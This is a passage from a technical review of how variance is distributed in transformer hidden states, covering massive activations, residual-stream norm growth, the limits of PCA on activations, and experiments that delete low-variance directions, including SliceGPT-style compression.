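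The first component's share of the variance is roughly k²/(k² + N) for N tokens, so an extreme token dominates once k is well above √N. If every text starts with such a token, more data does not reduce the effect, because N is then the length of one text. Shorter texts therefore concentrate the variance more.

An intervention confirms that hidden states with large norms cause the concentration in real models. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token in Llama 3 8B. The norm of that token's hidden state then stayed within twice that of the others, and the entropy of the singular values stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 on their scale instead of dropping to 0.02. Across several models, changes in the first token's norm and in this entropy had an average correlation of −0.9.

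### How massive activations arise and grow

The extreme length comes from massive activations, which are very large values in a few coordinates of a few tokens. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) uses the usual definition, taken from Sun and colleagues, which requires a value above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median. The affected token is usually the first, which many heads use as an attention sink. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces the jump in size to one layer, after which the first token's hidden state barely changes direction. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that some models, including Pythia-410M and Qwen2 7B, build up massive activations in more than one stage.

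McClendon and colleagues followed these values through training, using released checkpoints of the Pythia models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) and three smaller models of their own. The random seed determines which coordinates become massive. Three training runs of Pythia-410M had no coordinate in common among their top three. In the default run, the coordinates that ended up largest had reached their final ranks by about step 4,000 of 143,000.

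Their size depends on weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. The weights that write to a coordinate grow when the optimiser's push along them, as a fraction of their size, exceeds the decay coefficient λ. In Pythia, the raw gradients on these weights are about 0.0001, far too small to overcome a λ of 0.01. But AdamW divides each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, which turns a small, persistent gradient into a substantial push.

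If the push on an activation of size m is c/m and weight decay pulls back with strength λm, growth stops when the two are equal, at m = √(c/λ). When McClendon and colleagues varied λ, the peak size scaled roughly as 1/√λ, and without weight decay the size did not peak within the training run. But they inferred the c/m form from these same measurements, so the formula is more a description of the result than an explanation of it.

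The variance concentrates further later in training. In Pythia-410M, the top three coordinates' share of the affected token's squared length rose from 55% at step 16,000 to 99% at step 143,000, as other large coordinates shrank. McClendon and colleagues could not find what determines which coordinates stay large. They disturbed activations during training only in a 51-million-parameter model, whose large coordinates had not yet separated from the rest.

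Large values may help training by shrinking the gradients at the first token, which collects gradients from every later token that attends to it. Normalisation divides gradients as well as activations by the length of the hidden state, so a longer hidden state makes these gradients smaller. McClendon and colleagues removed large coordinates one at a time and found that the gradient's size times the token's root mean square stayed between 0.89 and 0.95. The effect therefore depends on the hidden state's total length, regardless of which coordinates contribute to it, and the large coordinates don't need to encode anything about the text to produce it.

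### Why single coordinates stand out

Large features in trained transformers are concentrated in a few coordinates, although in principle they should point in arbitrary directions and spread over many. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated why. They trained a 200-million-parameter model and measured the kurtosis of each hidden state's coordinates, which is the average fourth power of their deviation from the mean divided by the squared variance. Kurtosis is 3 for a Gaussian and higher when a few values are extreme. The trained model's kurtosis was far above 3, but after a random rotation of the hidden states it was almost exactly 3.

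They then tested the possible causes:

- Layer normalisation treats coordinates separately through its gain. A version with one gain for all coordinates, and no mean subtraction, left the extreme values in place.
- Rounding errors in computer arithmetic could favour keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. Rotating all the weights of a trained model barely changed its loss, which argues against this.
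- In two further models, the researchers inserted fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers during training. Both models trained as well as the original, and the kurtosis in their residual streams was about 3. With one shared rotation, the extreme values reappeared in the rotated coordinates that the layers used. With a different rotation at every read and write, they almost vanished.

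That left the Adam optimiser as the main suspected cause, because it rescales the gradient of each weight separately and so depends on the choice of coordinates. Elhage and colleagues called this conclusion provisional. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) later compared optimisers on GPT-2 models. Kurtosis was 140 with Adam, 70 with RMSProp, which also rescales each weight's gradient, and about 3 with plain gradient descent (SGD). The SGD model also had the highest perplexity, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of the optimiser from that of model quality. McClendon and colleagues cite stronger evidence from Park and colleagues, who trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens with a different optimiser and avoided the usual outliers.

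*S2D* (2026) concludes from such work that extreme magnitudes are mostly artefacts of optimisation that models don't need. The rotation experiments explain why high-variance directions line up with coordinates, but not why their variance is high. Rotating hidden states changes their kurtosis but leaves every eigenvalue of their covariance matrix the same, so a model can have no outlier coordinates and still have one direction with 99% of the variance. *S2D* has more direct evidence from its own method, which suppresses the extreme magnitudes. Accuracy stayed the same or improved, with a gain of 1.2% in one vision-language model.

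### Growth with depth

Hidden states also get longer from layer to layer. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, measured growth of about 4.5% per layer in GPT-2 XL between layers 5 and 41. At that rate, the length increases nearly fivefold over those 36 layers, and the squared length increases about 24-fold.

Their favoured explanation is that writing larger new features is easier than deleting old ones. To delete a feature, a layer must subtract exactly what an earlier layer added, but it receives only a normalised copy of the stream, which doesn't show the feature's original size. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) points out that a layer can match the length of the stream only on average, so it subtracts too much or too little for tokens whose activation vectors are unusually short or long.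 If each layer instead writes its features 4.5% larger than the previous layer's, the old features stay in the stream but matter less after normalisation.

Growth in the residual stream would be one source of low-variance directions. Suppose layer 5 writes a feature and no later layer changes it. If total variance grows with the squared length of the activations, the feature's share of the variance at layer 41 is about a twenty-fourth of its share at layer 5. A probe could still recover the feature, whether or not the late layers use it.

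The evidence for the explanation is mixed. Heimersheim and Turner fed random normalised vectors into each MLP, and from layer 30 to 43 the outputs grew at the same rate as in normal operation. The growth is therefore built into the weights, at least in those layers, but the experiment doesn't show what purpose it serves. The stream's length also falls in parts of some EleutherAI models, which should be rare if deletion is hard. The irregular changes in the first token's length fit the explanation better. The first token can attend only to itself, so its hidden state is predictable and later layers could learn exactly how much to subtract.

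Growth with depth also occurs in models other than GPT-2. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, confirmed it over 10 million tokens, mainly in Pythia models, and Srivastava and Kanan describe it as well known in pre-norm transformers. Engineers now try to limit it. LayerNorm Scaling multiplies the normalised input of layer ℓ by 1/√(ℓ + 1), and another method normalises each block's output.

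### Where the normalisation goes

Jha and Reagen trained models with normalisation in different places and compared the spectra of activations inside the MLP, rather than in the residual stream. An MLP multiplies its input by one matrix to get D activations, applies a nonlinear function to each, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the stream's dimension. The table gives the median participation ratio after the nonlinear function across the 12 layers of a GPT-2 model with 125 million parameters at its standard width. "Mixed" models normalise after the early layers and before the later ones.

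| Normalisation | D = 768 | D = 3,072 (standard) | D = 6,144 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before each layer | 292 | 1,002 | 1,822 |
| Mixed | 137 | 274 | 233 |
| After each layer | 95 | 240 | 71 |

As the MLP widens, the effective dimension stays at 30% to 38% of D with normalisation before the layer, but falls from 12% to about 1% of D with normalisation after it. Perplexity differs much less, at 2.71 with normalisation before the layer, 2.81 with mixed placement and 2.83 with normalisation after it.

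The order also changes from model to model. Jha and Reagen trained Llama-style models on ordinary web text and got these perplexities:

| Parameters | Before | Mixed | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 million | 34.2 | 33.9 | 33.6 |
| 130 million | 26.4 | 26.8 | 26.7 |
| 250 million | 24.5 | 24.2 | not trained (unstable) |
| 1.3 billion | 21.2 | 1,457 (training collapsed) | not trained (unstable) |

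In the smallest model, normalising after the layer gave the best perplexity and the higher effective dimension in the deeper layers. The main advantage of normalising before the layer may therefore be stable training in larger models. Replacing LayerNorm with RMSNorm made less difference than changing the placement.

Without normalisation, the spread of variance depends on the nonlinear function. With GELU, a smooth function common in language models, nearly all the variance in the first six MLPs stayed in a few directions, and perplexity rose from 2.71 to 3.22. With ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, the participation ratio increased by a factor of 20 to 300 within the first two MLPs, and perplexity rose only from 2.77 to 2.99.

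Jha and Reagen describe the nonlinear function as reinjecting variance into unused directions, which need not add information. If every hidden state lay on one line, 3,072 different ReLUs could turn that line into a curve running through many dimensions, but a single number would still identify each point on it. Using more dimensions also does not guarantee a better model. In models without normalisation layers, one constraint on the MLP weights gave a participation ratio above 600 and a perplexity of 3.12, while another gave a participation ratio of about 200 and a lower, and so better, perplexity of 3.00.

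Evidence on how the placement of normalisation affects the residual stream is weaker, because Li and Subramani's models differ in many other ways. In BERT Base, which normalises after each layer, 90% of the variance is spread over 461, 451 and 446 of the 768 components in the first, middle and last layers, so there is no collapse. This is expected, because rescaling every hidden state at each step prevents any token's hidden state from becoming hundreds of times longer than the rest, unless the learned gains are very uneven. But Llama, which normalises before each layer, does not collapse in their data either, apparently because the sample omits the start token.

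## What a singular-value analysis can and cannot show

A singular-value analysis ranks directions in a set of hidden states by the size of their singular values. Inferring from this ranking which directions the model uses can go wrong in two ways. A direction with almost no variance can still separate two groups of tokens nearly perfectly, and directions with equal true variance can be ranked differently in a finite sample.

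### What the top components guarantee

PCA rests on the Eckart–Young theorem. Let X be a matrix with one hidden state per row and singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_d. Keeping the first q singular values and setting the rest to zero gives the closest matrix of rank q to X in total squared error. The error is σ²_{q+1} + … + σ²_d. In *Principal component analysis*, Jolliffe and Cadima (2016) describe this geometrically, with the first q components of centred data spanning the q-dimensional subspace closest to the points.

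Any q-dimensional subspace captures energy w₁σ₁² + w₂σ₂² + …, where w_k is the squared length of the singular vector v_k's projection onto the subspace. Each weight lies between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to q, so the total is largest when the q largest singular values have weight 1 and the others have weight 0.

The theorem bounds how far the hidden states lie from a subspace. If the top q components hold 99% of the variance, the average squared distance of the hidden states from the subspace those components span is 1% of the total variance. The theorem also implies that replacing everything outside the subspace with its mean changes the output of a linear reader g·h by at most |g|√λ_{q+1}, as a root mean square. But g comes from the model's weights, and the spectrum of the hidden states contains no information about it.

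Spectra can also show differences between layers or models if the researcher uses the same tokens and treats the mean and normalisation the same way. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues made such a comparison when they removed one MLP's contribution and found that the concentration of variance disappeared.

The theorem does not involve labels, later layers or a loss function, and it treats an error of a given size the same in every direction. It therefore cannot show whether a direction is decodable, used or dispensable.

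### A direction with 0.05% of the variance

Suppose tokens fall into two equally common classes, such as those the model predicts correctly and those it gets wrong. Within each class, the hidden states are Gaussian, with variance 100 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second. The class means are equal along the first axis and differ by 0.4 along the second.

1. The total variance along the second axis is 0.01 + 0.2² = 0.05, which is 0.05% of the overall 100.05.
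2. The standard deviation within a class is 0.1, so the means are 4 standard deviations apart.
3. The AUROC along this axis is Φ(4/√2) ≈ 0.998, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

A researcher who keeps only the first principal component retains 99.95% of the variance and can do no better than guess the class.

The best linear direction for separating two such classes is Σ⁻¹δ, where Σ is the covariance within a class and δ is the difference between the means. Here it is (0, 40). The squared separation, in standard deviations, is

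δᵀΣ⁻¹δ = Σ_k (δ·v_k)²/λ_k,

where the sum runs over the principal components of Σ. Each component contributes its squared mean difference divided by its variance, so for a given difference, low variance is an advantage.

Now suppose the means also differ by 2 along the first axis. The difference δ = (2, 0.4) is about 11° from that axis, and projecting onto δ gives an AUROC of only 0.56. Projecting onto Σ⁻¹δ = (0.02, 40) still gives 0.998. A plain difference of means, which researchers often use to find a feature or steer a model, can therefore miss most of the available information even when the two classes are easy to separate.

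Statisticians debated whether low-variance directions are useful long before language models existed. A common way to predict an outcome from many correlated variables is to replace the variables with their principal components and drop those with the least variance. The textbook writers Mosteller and Tukey defended this on the grounds that nature is "tricky, but not downright mean". *A Note on the Use of Principal Components in Regression* (Jolliffe, 1982) gave four counterexamples in which low-variance components were useful for prediction.

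| Outcome | Variables | Small component that mattered | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chemical-engineering measurement | 9 | eighth | 0.06% |
| Date of monsoon onset | 10 | tenth | under 1% |
| An economic variable | 6 | fourth and fifth | 0.25% and 0.04% |
| Height of the cloud base at Cardiff Airport | 3 | third | 0.4% |

The last example has a simple physical explanation. Surface temperature and dewpoint (the temperature at which the air would be saturated) rise and fall together, so their sum has high variance and their difference has low variance. Cloud height depends on humidity, which the difference measures, so the smallest component was easily the best predictor. The same would be true in a network that represents two strongly correlated quantities and uses the difference between them.

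Jolliffe picked these cases to refute a rule, so they don't show how often small components matter. He also noted that only the large components were important in the original analyses of the two best-known earlier examples.

### Features that a network uses equally

Researchers can decide in advance which features matter in a trained network, unlike in weather data. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a small MLP with 32 binary inputs to produce two outputs. The easy one was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned both perfectly, including on new inputs, and a linear classifier computed both from the same final hidden layer.

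*Representation biases*, a 2025 follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, reports that the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard feature for about 5%. The researchers measured these shares by predicting each neuron's activation from the feature's value, using a regression fitted on one set of inputs and tested on another.

They then kept only the layer's top principal components. Two were enough for perfect accuracy on the easy feature, but accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four. When they removed the top components instead, the hard feature was more robust than the easy one.

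An intervention confirmed that the network used both features. The researchers took the difference between the average hidden states with and without a feature, and added or subtracted multiples of it. This flipped the network's answer for that feature on every input and left its answer for the other feature unchanged unless the change along the hard feature's direction was extremely large. Flipping the answer for the hard feature took a smaller change, so the network was more sensitive along the lower-variance direction.

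The gap has several causes. Features take up more variance when the network learns them earlier or when they appear more often in the training data. Hard features can also be computed in several ways, which spreads their variance over more directions. When the researchers trained the hard feature first and counted every pattern of its four inputs as part of its representation, the gap vanished. Some of the variance that seemed to be missing was therefore present, but a regression on the feature's value alone could not detect it.

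The pattern has exceptions. Fully trained networks slightly favoured the hard feature when trained with the Adam optimiser and moderate dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training). The ResNet, a type of image network, represented shape more strongly than colour although it learned colour faster. So a feature's share of the variance does not reliably measure its difficulty either.

In the follow-up, Lampinen and colleagues argue that PCA still leads researchers to overlook features that the network uses, even if "bias" is the wrong word because the differences in variance reflect real differences in what the network computes. They also concede that ignoring variance would be a mistake. The small network's outputs depend on only two dimensions of its final layer, so most of the rest is noise.

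These experiments show that less variance does not imply less use. They are weaker evidence about the far tail of a language model's spectrum, because a feature that has 5% of the variance and appears among the first few components is large compared with the thousandth of 4,096 components.

High decodability doesn't imply high variance. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a speech model's hidden states. The probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but these scores don't show which explains more of the variance in the hidden states. To measure that, Shen and colleagues predict the hidden states from a set of features, leave out one feature at a time and record how much the unexplained variance rises. This also separates the effects of correlated features, but the method is observational and cannot show which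 features the model uses.

### Slopes that come from sampling

If hidden states had 4,096 independent Gaussian coordinates, each with variance 1, every direction would have the same variance and the true spectrum would be flat. PCA on a finite sample would still return a sloping spectrum. According to the Marchenko–Pastur law, the sample eigenvalues for N tokens in d dimensions would spread from about (1 − √(d/N))² to (1 + √(d/N))².

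| Independent tokens | Smallest eigenvalue | Largest eigenvalue | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 0.09 | 2.9 | 34 |
| 16,384 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 0.64 | 1.45 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.88 | 1.13 | 1.3 |

The first row matches Salfati's PCA of Mistral 7B, which used 8,192 tokens for 4,096 dimensions. For GPT-2, which has only 768 dimensions, the same number of tokens would give a range of 0.48 to 1.7. So even with identical texts, the tails of the two models' spectra are not directly comparable. Noise of this kind could not, however, explain the finding that two directions hold 90% of GPT-2's variance.

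The important quantity is the ratio of tokens to dimensions. *On the Marčenko-Pastur law for linear time series* (2013) explains that sample eigenvalues do not converge to the true ones if the dimension grows in proportion to the sample size.

The eigenvectors are unreliable too. In the flat example they are arbitrary, so a second sample would give an unrelated set. Burda and Jarosz (2021), in *Cleaning large-dimensional covariance matrices for correlated samples*, note that when d and N are comparable, the cosine between a sample eigenvector and a true one is typically of order 1/√d. In 4,096 dimensions that is about 0.016, or an angle of 89°. A researcher who interprets "component 3,000" may therefore be describing sampling noise.

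The instability arises because PCA has trouble separating directions with similar variances, not because the variances are small. In every sample, PCA will find the single direction in which LayerNorm's outputs never vary, because its variance is clearly different from that of its neighbours. The span of many small components can also be stable, even though the individual components are not, if a clear gap separates them from the larger ones. A power-law spectrum like the one Conjecture found in GPT-2 has no such gap.

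Tokens from the same text are also correlated, so a sample contains less information than its size suggests. In *Eigenvalue density of empirical covariance matrix for correlated samples*, Burda, Jurkiewicz and Wacław study correlations that decay as exp(−t/τ), where t is the distance between two samples. When d/N is small, the spectrum looks as if N had been divided by coth(1/τ), which is about 10 for τ = 10. Their full formula also covers larger ratios. For 8,192 tokens in 4,096 dimensions with a flat true spectrum, a correlation time of two tokens widens the range of sample eigenvalues from 0.09–2.9 to about 0.05–4.8.

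The problem is worse when correlations decay more slowly. Hisakado and Kaneko (2023), in *Deformation of Marchenko-Pastur distribution for the correlated time series*, found that the largest eigenvalue has no finite limit if correlations fall as a power of distance with an exponent of ½ or less. These models also assume that every direction has the same correlation pattern, but in real text a feature such as topic or language may stay constant for a whole passage. Salfati's 8,192 tokens came from 32 passages, so they would include only 32 independent observations of such a feature.

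The same noise affects the optimal direction Σ⁻¹δ, because computing it requires inverting the estimated covariance matrix. For N independent Gaussian samples in d dimensions, the estimated inverse is too large on average by a factor of (N − 1)/(N − d − 2). In 4,096 dimensions, this factor is 2 for 8,192 samples and 5.5 for 5,000, and it becomes infinite at 4,098. *Fundamental Limits of Stability Inference in High-Dimensional Complex Systems* (2026) recommends replacing N with the effective number of samples when the samples are correlated.

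Random error in the estimated covariance changes the direction, which a constant factor alone would not do. If the class means are known exactly and only the covariance is estimated, the squared separation on new data is multiplied by about 1 − d/N. For two classes 4 standard deviations apart, the AUROC is 0.998 along the true direction, 0.977 along the direction estimated from 8,192 independent tokens, and about 0.89 with 5,000.

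Salfati also applied canonical correlation analysis (CCA) to blocks 15 and 31 of Mistral. CCA finds directions in two sets of hidden states whose coordinates are most strongly correlated. The top 128 CCA directions overlapped by only 4% with the top 128 principal components. But if overlap means the average squared cosine, two random 128-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space overlap by about 3%. So the overlap would be low whether CCA had found important low-variance directions or noise. With 8,192 samples and 4,096 dimensions on each side, plain CCA can find correlations close to 1 between two independent datasets. Salfati used a penalty that limits this effect, and also reports that CCA directions predict the later block 23% better than principal components do. The prediction result is stronger evidence if it holds on new text.

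### The mean and the choice of prompts

Some researchers run an SVD on hidden states without first subtracting their mean. Suppose the variance is 9 along one axis and 1 along the other, and the mean is (6, 6). With the mean removed, the principal components are the two axes. Without that step, the SVD uses the matrix

[45 36; 36 37],

whose first eigenvector lies about 42° from the first axis. The energies along its two eigenvectors are 77.2 and 4.8, but the variances along them are 5.4 and 4.6. The supposedly small direction has more than four times the variance of the true low-variance direction.

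A common remedy is to skip the first uncentred component, assuming that it represents the mean. In the example, this leaves the same wrong direction. *Capturing the Denoising Effect of PCA via Compression Ratio* (2022) shows that the remedy is exact if the first uncentred eigenvector points along the mean, because component i of the centred data then equals component i + 1 of the uncentred data. *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data* (Kim and You, 2023) derives how large the mean must be for its direction to be close to the first singular vector.

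The problem is hard to detect from the spectrum. Adding a mean to the data increases every squared singular value, but each one after the first stays at or below the next larger squared singular value of the centred data. In the example, 4.8 lies between 1 and 9. The directions can also look similar overall but differ in detail. When Kim and You plotted a standard dataset of iris flowers with and without centring, the two plots had nearly the same shape, but most individual points had moved.

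Singular values can be computed with or without first subtracting the mean activation. Neither choice is wrong, because the model receives the mean along with everything else. But deleting a direction by setting its coordinate to zero also removes the coordinate's mean, a constant that later layers may rely on. Setting the coordinate to its mean removes only the variation.

The ranking also depends on which texts the researcher chose, since PCA finds the directions that vary in that dataset. Suppose English and French tokens differ by 10 on average along some direction, with a variance of 1 within each language. The total variance along that direction is 1 in an English-only sample, about 2 if 1% of the tokens are French, and 26 if half are. A low-variance direction may therefore encode something that hardly changed in the sample, especially when a study uses one type of prompt. A few extreme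 tokens can also distort the ranking, as Llama's start token does.

A truncated model can likewise work on familiar inputs and fail on others. Lampinen and colleagues describe work by Friedman and others in which keeping only the top components of a transformer's keys and queries preserved its behaviour on ordinary inputs but not on harder ones. Behaviour on the harder inputs may depend on features with less variance, though nobody has confirmed this for those models.

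### Reasons to keep only the top components

Still, dropping small components is often sensible when data are limited. Suppose an outcome equals Σ β_k z_k plus noise of variance s², where z_k is the coordinate along component k and has variance λ_k. With N tokens, the estimate of β_k has variance of about s²/(Nλ_k). If one component has a ten-thousandth of the variance of another, the standard error of its coefficient is therefore about 100 times as large.

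Multiplying the variance of the estimated coefficient by λ_k gives the prediction error it causes, which is about s²/N for every component. Dropping the component replaces that error with one of λ_kβ_k², so dropping it reduces the error when λ_kβ_k² is less than s²/N. If all the coefficients have similar sizes, the components that meet this condition will be those with the smallest λ_k.

Dropping components can greatly reduce the error from estimating coefficients. Fitting a regression on all 4,096 components to 8,192 independent tokens doubles the expected squared error on new data, compared with knowing the true coefficients. Using 100 components increases it by only about 1%, plus any error from leaving out the other components. *Selecting principal components in regression* describes the dispute as one between those who drop components by eigenvalue because this is guaranteed to reduce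 variance and those who object that it may introduce bias.

Large components are also easier to estimate. If 4,095 directions have variance 1 and one has variance 100, PCA on a sample of 8,192 tokens finds the large direction to within about 4°. If that direction's variance were less than about 1.7, PCA could not find it at all. A result based on a few large components is therefore much more likely to replicate than one based on a particular small component.

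Shrinkage is a compromise that avoids discarding any direction. The Ledoit–Wolf method, which Burda and Jarosz describe, replaces the estimated covariance matrix E with αE + (1 − α)I, where I is the identity matrix and the data determine α. This raises the smallest eigenvalues, so noise along the corresponding directions has less influence on the inverse. Penalties on a probe's weights work in a similar way.

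These are reasons for caution about a researcher's estimates, but they are much weaker evidence about the model itself. Its weights come from training on far more tokens than any such analysis uses, so it can rely on a direction that 8,192 tokens are too few to identify.

### Controls

The first requirement is to test both the components and any probe trained on them on held-out data, split by whole texts so that neighbouring tokens don't appear in both sets. In the flat example with 8,192 tokens, the last component has a variance of 0.09 in the sample used to compute it but about 1 in a new sample. Measuring every component's variance on new text therefore shows how much of the slope is real.

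A study of low-variance directions also needs random subspaces of the same rank for comparison. If a probe on the last 205 of 4,096 components predicts the model's mistakes, a probe on 205 random directions might do equally well, because information about mistakes may be spread throughout the hidden state. A random subspace of this size contains 5% of the variance on average, usually much more than the last 205 components do. A second set of random subspaces, drawn from outside the top components, would keep a few very large directions from dominating the comparison.

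Removing a low-variance subspace may make a model's confidence less accurate simply because it makes the model worse at predicting text. The experiment therefore needs a comparison with removing another subspace that raises the loss by the same amount. Only a larger effect on confidence than in this comparison would suggest that the low-variance subspace has a special role in uncertainty. Small interventions are also better than large ones where they suffice because, as Lampinen and colleagues warn, a strong intervention on one feature can overwhelm the contributions of others and make that feature look like the only mechanism.

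Finally, the researcher should repeat the whole analysis with shuffled labels. With 8,192 tokens in 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can perfectly separate two randomly assigned classes about half the time, so a perfect training score is not evidence that the activations encode the label. If all tokens in a text share a label, the researcher should shuffle labels between texts. Shuffling them between individual tokens would break the correlations within each text and make chance results look rarer than they are. Hewitt and Liang, cited by Shen and colleagues, make a related argument that probing needs a control task to check whether a successful probe has found structure in the model's hidden states or has simply learned the task itself.

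## Experiments that delete or disturb directions ranked by variance

If the model did not use its low-variance directions, deleting them would not change its predictions. The results of deletion experiments seem to conflict. In GPT-2, removing about 0.1% of the variance tripled perplexity, yet engineers shrink much larger models by cutting their smallest principal components, often with a modest loss in performance. Much of the conflict disappears once we work out how much a deletion should harm predictions and compare how much each experiment removed.

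### The expected cost of a deletion

Let z = v·(h − μ) be a token's coordinate along a principal component v, measured from the mean. Replacing the coordinate by its mean moves the hidden state from h to h − zv. If g is the slope of the loss along v at h, and κ is the curvature (the second derivative), the loss on that token changes by about −zg + ½z²κ. Averaging over tokens gives

cost ≈ −E[zg] + ½E[z²κ].

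If the curvature is unrelated to z, the last term is half the variance along v times the average curvature.

The first-order term is usually small in a trained model. E[zg] is the rate at which the average loss would change if z grew by the same small fraction on every token. Training can produce that growth by increasing the weights that act on v, so it should already have made any reduction in loss that this allows. On text unlike the training data, the term can be larger, and deleting v can lower the loss.

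So deleting a low-variance direction raises the loss only slightly if the curvature is similar in all directions, but the curvature can differ between them. Deleting a component with variance 100 and curvature 0.0001 raises the loss by 0.005 nats (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural). Deleting one with variance 0.01 and curvature 10 raises it by 0.05 nats, ten times as much. Principal components are uncorrelated, so when the curvature is the same for every token, the increases from deleting several of them add up. Deleting thousands of components can therefore raise the loss a lot, even if each one adds little.

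The average loss can also understate the importance of a direction that matters on only a few tokens. Suppose a coordinate is 10 on one token in a thousand and 0 on the rest, which gives it a variance of about 0.1. If deleting it raises the loss on that token by 5 nats, the average loss rises by only 0.005 nats. A feature that signals a rare kind of uncertainty could behave like this.

Finally, the formula holds only for small changes and assumes that the mean is a harmless replacement, which is not always true. When Salfati set the output of Mistral 7B's last MLP to zero, perplexity rose by 3.05. Setting the output to its mean raised perplexity by 4.51.

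### Keeping only the top components of GPT-2

Salfati computed the principal components of GPT-2's residual stream from 8,192 tokens of Wikipedia text, projected the hidden states at blocks 3 to 8 onto the top few components, and measured perplexity on held-out passages. The last column below shows the increase in log perplexity, which is the extra loss per token.

| Components kept | Variance kept | Perplexity | Extra loss (nats) |
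|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 | 4.29 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 | 2.41 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 | 1.13 |
| 768 (all) | 100% | 47 | 0 |

The 512 smallest components clearly matter as a group. If curvature were equal in every direction, the extra loss would be proportional to the variance removed. Scaling down from the first row would then give an extra loss of 0.86 nats for removing 1% of the variance and 0.09 nats for removing 0.1%. The measured extra loss for removing 0.1% is 13 times that prediction.

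Salfati's formula for importance, variance times sensitivity, does not explain the deletion test's result. If sensitivity is uniform, as the noise test found, the last 512 components would have only about a thousandth of the total importance. The two tests therefore conflict.

The size of the noise may be part of the answer. Salfati added noise along each component with a standard deviation of 1% of the length of the token's hidden state. The two largest components share 90% of the variance, so the noise was under 2% of their natural standard deviation. The last 512 share about 0.1%, so the noise was about seven times theirs. The test also disturbed one direction at a time and averaged over tokens, so it could miss damage that appears only when many directions are removed together or only on certain tokens.

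Extreme tokens could explain why removing so little variance does so much damage. Each calibration passage had 256 tokens. If the first token's hidden state were 48 times as long as the others, it would account for about 90% of the variance. Removing 1% of the total would then remove a tenth of the ordinary tokens' variance, and keeping only 8 components would remove half of it. Salfati does not report excluding first tokens. But extreme tokens would raise the expected damage by the same factor in every row, so they can't explain why the damage grows so slowly from row to row.

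The loss flattens as the deletions get larger. If we scale up from the 1.13 nats in the third row with a quadratic formula, removing 5% of the variance should raise the loss by 56 nats. But a model that guessed uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would have a loss of only 10.8 nats. These deletions are too large for a quadratic formula, so the ratios between the rows are weak evidence about the curvature along particular directions.

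Errors also compound across blocks, because each projection changes the input to the next block. Salfati saw this in a related experiment, where replacing Mistral's last block with a linear map of rank 773 raised perplexity by 1.71, but replacing five blocks one after another raised it by 151. Normalisation may add to the damage in GPT-2. If the top components mostly describe first tokens, little of an ordinary token's activation remains after the projection, and LayerNorm rescales that remainder to full length.

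The evaluation used only 16 passages, far below the 1,000 or more that Salfati recommends for measuring perplexity in deployment, but sampling error is very unlikely to explain a rise in perplexity from 47 to 3,441. The lack of a random-subspace control is a more serious problem, because a random set of 256 directions would keep about a third of the variance and might well do worse than the top 256. The experiment shows that the remaining 512 directions are useful, but not that variance is a poor guide to which 256 to keep.

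In Mistral, the variance directions and the predictive directions overlap by 4%, which is close to chance, so comparing them does not settle this either. Salfati works at fraQtl AI Research, where a companion paper argues for compressing models by quantisation (storing numbers less precisely) instead of dropping dimensions. The GPT-2 result favours that approach. The code and raw outputs are available only on request.

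### Cutting the smallest components from larger models

The best evidence on the other side also comes from compression. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) rotates the residual stream so that its coordinates are principal components, ordered from largest to smallest variance. This rotation does not change the model's output. The method then deletes the last coordinates, along with the matching rows and columns of the weight matrices, which makes the model narrower and removes every layer's access to the deleted directions.

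Deleting low-variance directions removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama-2 70B and OPT 66B, and both models kept 99% of their zero-shot performance. Phi-2, a much smaller model, kept 90%. The narrower Llama needed about two thirds of the original compute.

In *IrekoGPT*, Moriello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to four models. They computed the components from 262,144 tokens of WikiText-2, 32 times as many as in the GPT-2 experiment, and measured perplexity on the same dataset.

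| Components removed | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 6.24 | 9.75 | 16.71 |
| 10% | 5.93 | 8.05 | 12.69 | 18.51 |
| 20% | 6.82 | 11.29 | 16.36 | 20.42 |
| 30% | 8.52 | 19.41 | 23.31 | 23.39 |
| 35% | 10.18 | 27.02 | 29.20 | 26.38 |

Removing the 10% of components with the least variance raises the loss by 0.08 to 0.26 nats. Removing 30% raises it by 0.44 nats in Llama-2-7B but 1.13 in Llama-3.1-8B, although both models have 4,096 dimensions. GPT-2's loss also rose by 1.13 nats when it kept only a third of its components in six blocks. Llama-3.1's training data contained several times as much text as Llama-2's, which may have led the model to use more of its dimensions, but Moriello and colleagues do not test this. The 99% figure for Llama-2 70B is therefore a poor guide to newer models.

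The compression results and the GPT-2 result therefore conflict less than they seem to. Salfati kept at most a third of the components, whereas the models in the table kept at least 65%. Both results are consistent with a long range of useful components followed by a tail whose removal does less harm, though still some. A few extreme tokens also matter less in the compression results, because they may take up one or two of the top components but leave thousands for everything else.

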